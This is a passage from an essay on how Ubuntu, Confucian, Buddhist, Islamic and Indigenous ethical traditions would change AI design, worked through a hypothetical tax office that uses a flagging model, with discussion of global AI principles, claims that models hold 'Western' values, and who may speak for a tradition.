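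The claim that certain ethical traditions dominate matters only if following others would change what designers do. Some scholars from those other traditions have explained what would change.

Sabelo Mhlambi starts from Ubuntu, the southern African idea that a person becomes a person through other people. In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), he argues that AI inherited a view of the person as a rational individual, and that this view has long helped to exclude people whom the powerful considered less rational. He objects to leaving marginalised communities out of design, treating people's data as a commodity and concentrating power in a few companies. His remedies therefore concern who owns and builds AI as much as how it behaves.

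In *Rituals and Machines* (2019), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong raises the Confucian concern that people become good at moral judgement by practising it, and lose that practice when machines decide for them. Confucian ethics emphasises ritual, including everyday forms such as greeting a guest properly, because rituals train people to notice what others are due. A designer who followed Wong would ask how a system affects its users' character.

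In *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020), Soraj Hongladarom argues from a Buddhist standpoint that AI is excellent only if it is technically good and also ethically good, which includes helping to relieve suffering. He also defends privacy, but because Buddhists deny that there is a permanent self to own it, he bases his defense on what privacy does for people.

*Islamic Virtue-Based Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Amana Raquib and colleagues, uses the higher objectives of Islamic law, which traditionally include protecting faith, life, intellect, family and property. Faith and family have no counterpart on value sensitive design's list of values. The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), which grew out of workshops in Hawaii, recommends that developers begin with a particular place and community and respect that community's authority over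 its data. Some of its contributors had earlier asked whether people's duty to look after their relationships could extend to AI systems.

### Two different tax offices

None of these writers discusses tax inquiries, so what follows extends their ideas, starting with Ubuntu. In a hypothetical case, the model flags a shopkeeper, and officers write to her suppliers and her landlord to check her figures. They find nothing wrong and close the file. Her suppliers now want cash in advance, and her landlord has become wary of renewing the lease, but by the office's present standards the matter is over because she owes nothing and has no decision to appeal.

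If harm to a person includes damage to her relationships, the office still has something to put right. An Ubuntu version of the values hierarchy would add the requirement that *when an inquiry finds no fault, the office tells everyone it contacted and asks the taxpayer what else would repair the damage.* The compliance officer would then count completed repairs as well as wrong flags. Consent would be harder to settle, because the office would normally ask the shopkeeper before writing to anyone again, but a more communal reading might also give a say to the relatives who work in her shop.

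In a Confucian office, the changes would start with the officers. One who confirms flags all day may gradually lose the ability to tell a dishonest return from a muddled one, and may stop seeing the taxpayer as someone to whom she owes courtesy. The new requirement would be that *each officer handles one case in twenty from beginning to end without the model, meets the taxpayer, and discusses with a senior colleague how she treated them.*

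The office already has a practical reason to let officers form a view before they see a score: it may help them catch errors. If the office did it for that reason alone and a trial showed no improvement, it would drop the practice to save money. Under the Confucian requirement, the office would continue the practice because its purpose is to keep officers capable of judging well. An officer with 400 cases a year would handle 20 this way, and her managers would have to reduce her targets accordingly.

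Both requirements have a place in European thought. Aristotle also believed that people become good through practice, and a Kantian might agree that the office owes the shopkeeper an apology. But the traditions have different priorities, so an office that starts from individual rights can arrive at both requirements but may take a long time to do so.

### Do shared principles show convergence?

Defenders of the existing guidelines can point to apparent worldwide agreement with them. According to *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025), 193 states have adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, whose ten principles include fairness, privacy and human oversight. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025), a review of earlier reviews, found that the literature consistently emphasises transparency and accountability most.

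The UNESCO recommendation is the better evidence because governments from every region took part in negotiating it, which makes it hard to argue that privacy or fairness is a purely Western concern. Document counts are less convincing, since authors copy from one another. If the lists in 30 guidelines come from the same source, they add little to the case that the list is right. Jobin and colleagues also found that the documents differ on what the shared principles mean, why they matter and how to put them into practice.

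Governments that accept a text about transparency and fairness haven't thereby rejected principles its drafters left out, such as solidarity. Solidarity appears in six of those 84 documents, and might have appeared in more if people in other places had written them. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that other traditions reject the listed principles, but it doesn't answer the complaint that they would have added others.

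### How much does "Western" explain?

The word "Western" covers people who disagree widely about ethics. For example, Kantians and utilitarians give a tax office opposite advice about investigating innocent people to raise revenue. Feedback-trained models also express opinions unlike those of many Americans, especially poorer, more religious and more conservative ones. Uruguay, one of the two countries with survey responses closest to GPT's in 2023, isn't a country most critics mean by "Western".

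Zhang and colleagues give another reason for caution. They sorted the survey's respondents into five broad types and concluded that countries differ mainly in how many people of each type they have. The largest type, with 37% of respondents, is curious and open to new things. Advanced models most closely match a much rarer type, about 10% of respondents, who score high on stimulation, power and self-direction. If that is right, the people whom models represent badly live in every country, including the United States.

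Critics would do better to name the group they mean. A survey can test the claim that "models favour the views of liberal, well-educated Americans", and the tax office can use that claim to see whose complaints its overseer might miss. The claim that "models are Western" is harder to test and less useful to the tax office. "Western" is still a reasonable term for describing who writes guidelines, because the imbalance between continents there is large and easy to count.

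### Who speaks for a tradition?

People who write about Ubuntu or Confucian ethics are usually academics, and many publish in English for an international audience. The people whose tradition they describe may not recognise their account of it. Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued in *The End of Ubuntu* (2013) that the revival of Ubuntu was largely a project of the new South African elite and had little to do with how most people now live. Governments also have reasons to promote a version of a tradition that suits them. A minister who wants obedient citizens may claim that Confucian harmony rules out complaints about the government, though officials also have a duty in Confucian texts to remonstrate with a ruler who does wrong.

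The objection that nobody chose Mhlambi or Wong to speak for their communities applies equally to Kant. People cite Kant because they think his arguments are good, and designers can treat Mhlambi and Wong the same way. The merit of requiring repairs to a shopkeeper's reputation doesn't depend on how many South Africans believe in Ubuntu. The number of believers matters only when someone claims that a rule is legitimate because a community holds it.

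The Indigenous position paper says that each community will have its own approach, and that reading the paper is no substitute for a lasting relationship with a particular community. For the tax office, this means that hiring an expert on Ubuntu wouldn't excuse it from talking to the shopkeeper. She may want the office to send the letters to her suppliers, or she may prefer that it never mention her name to them again.
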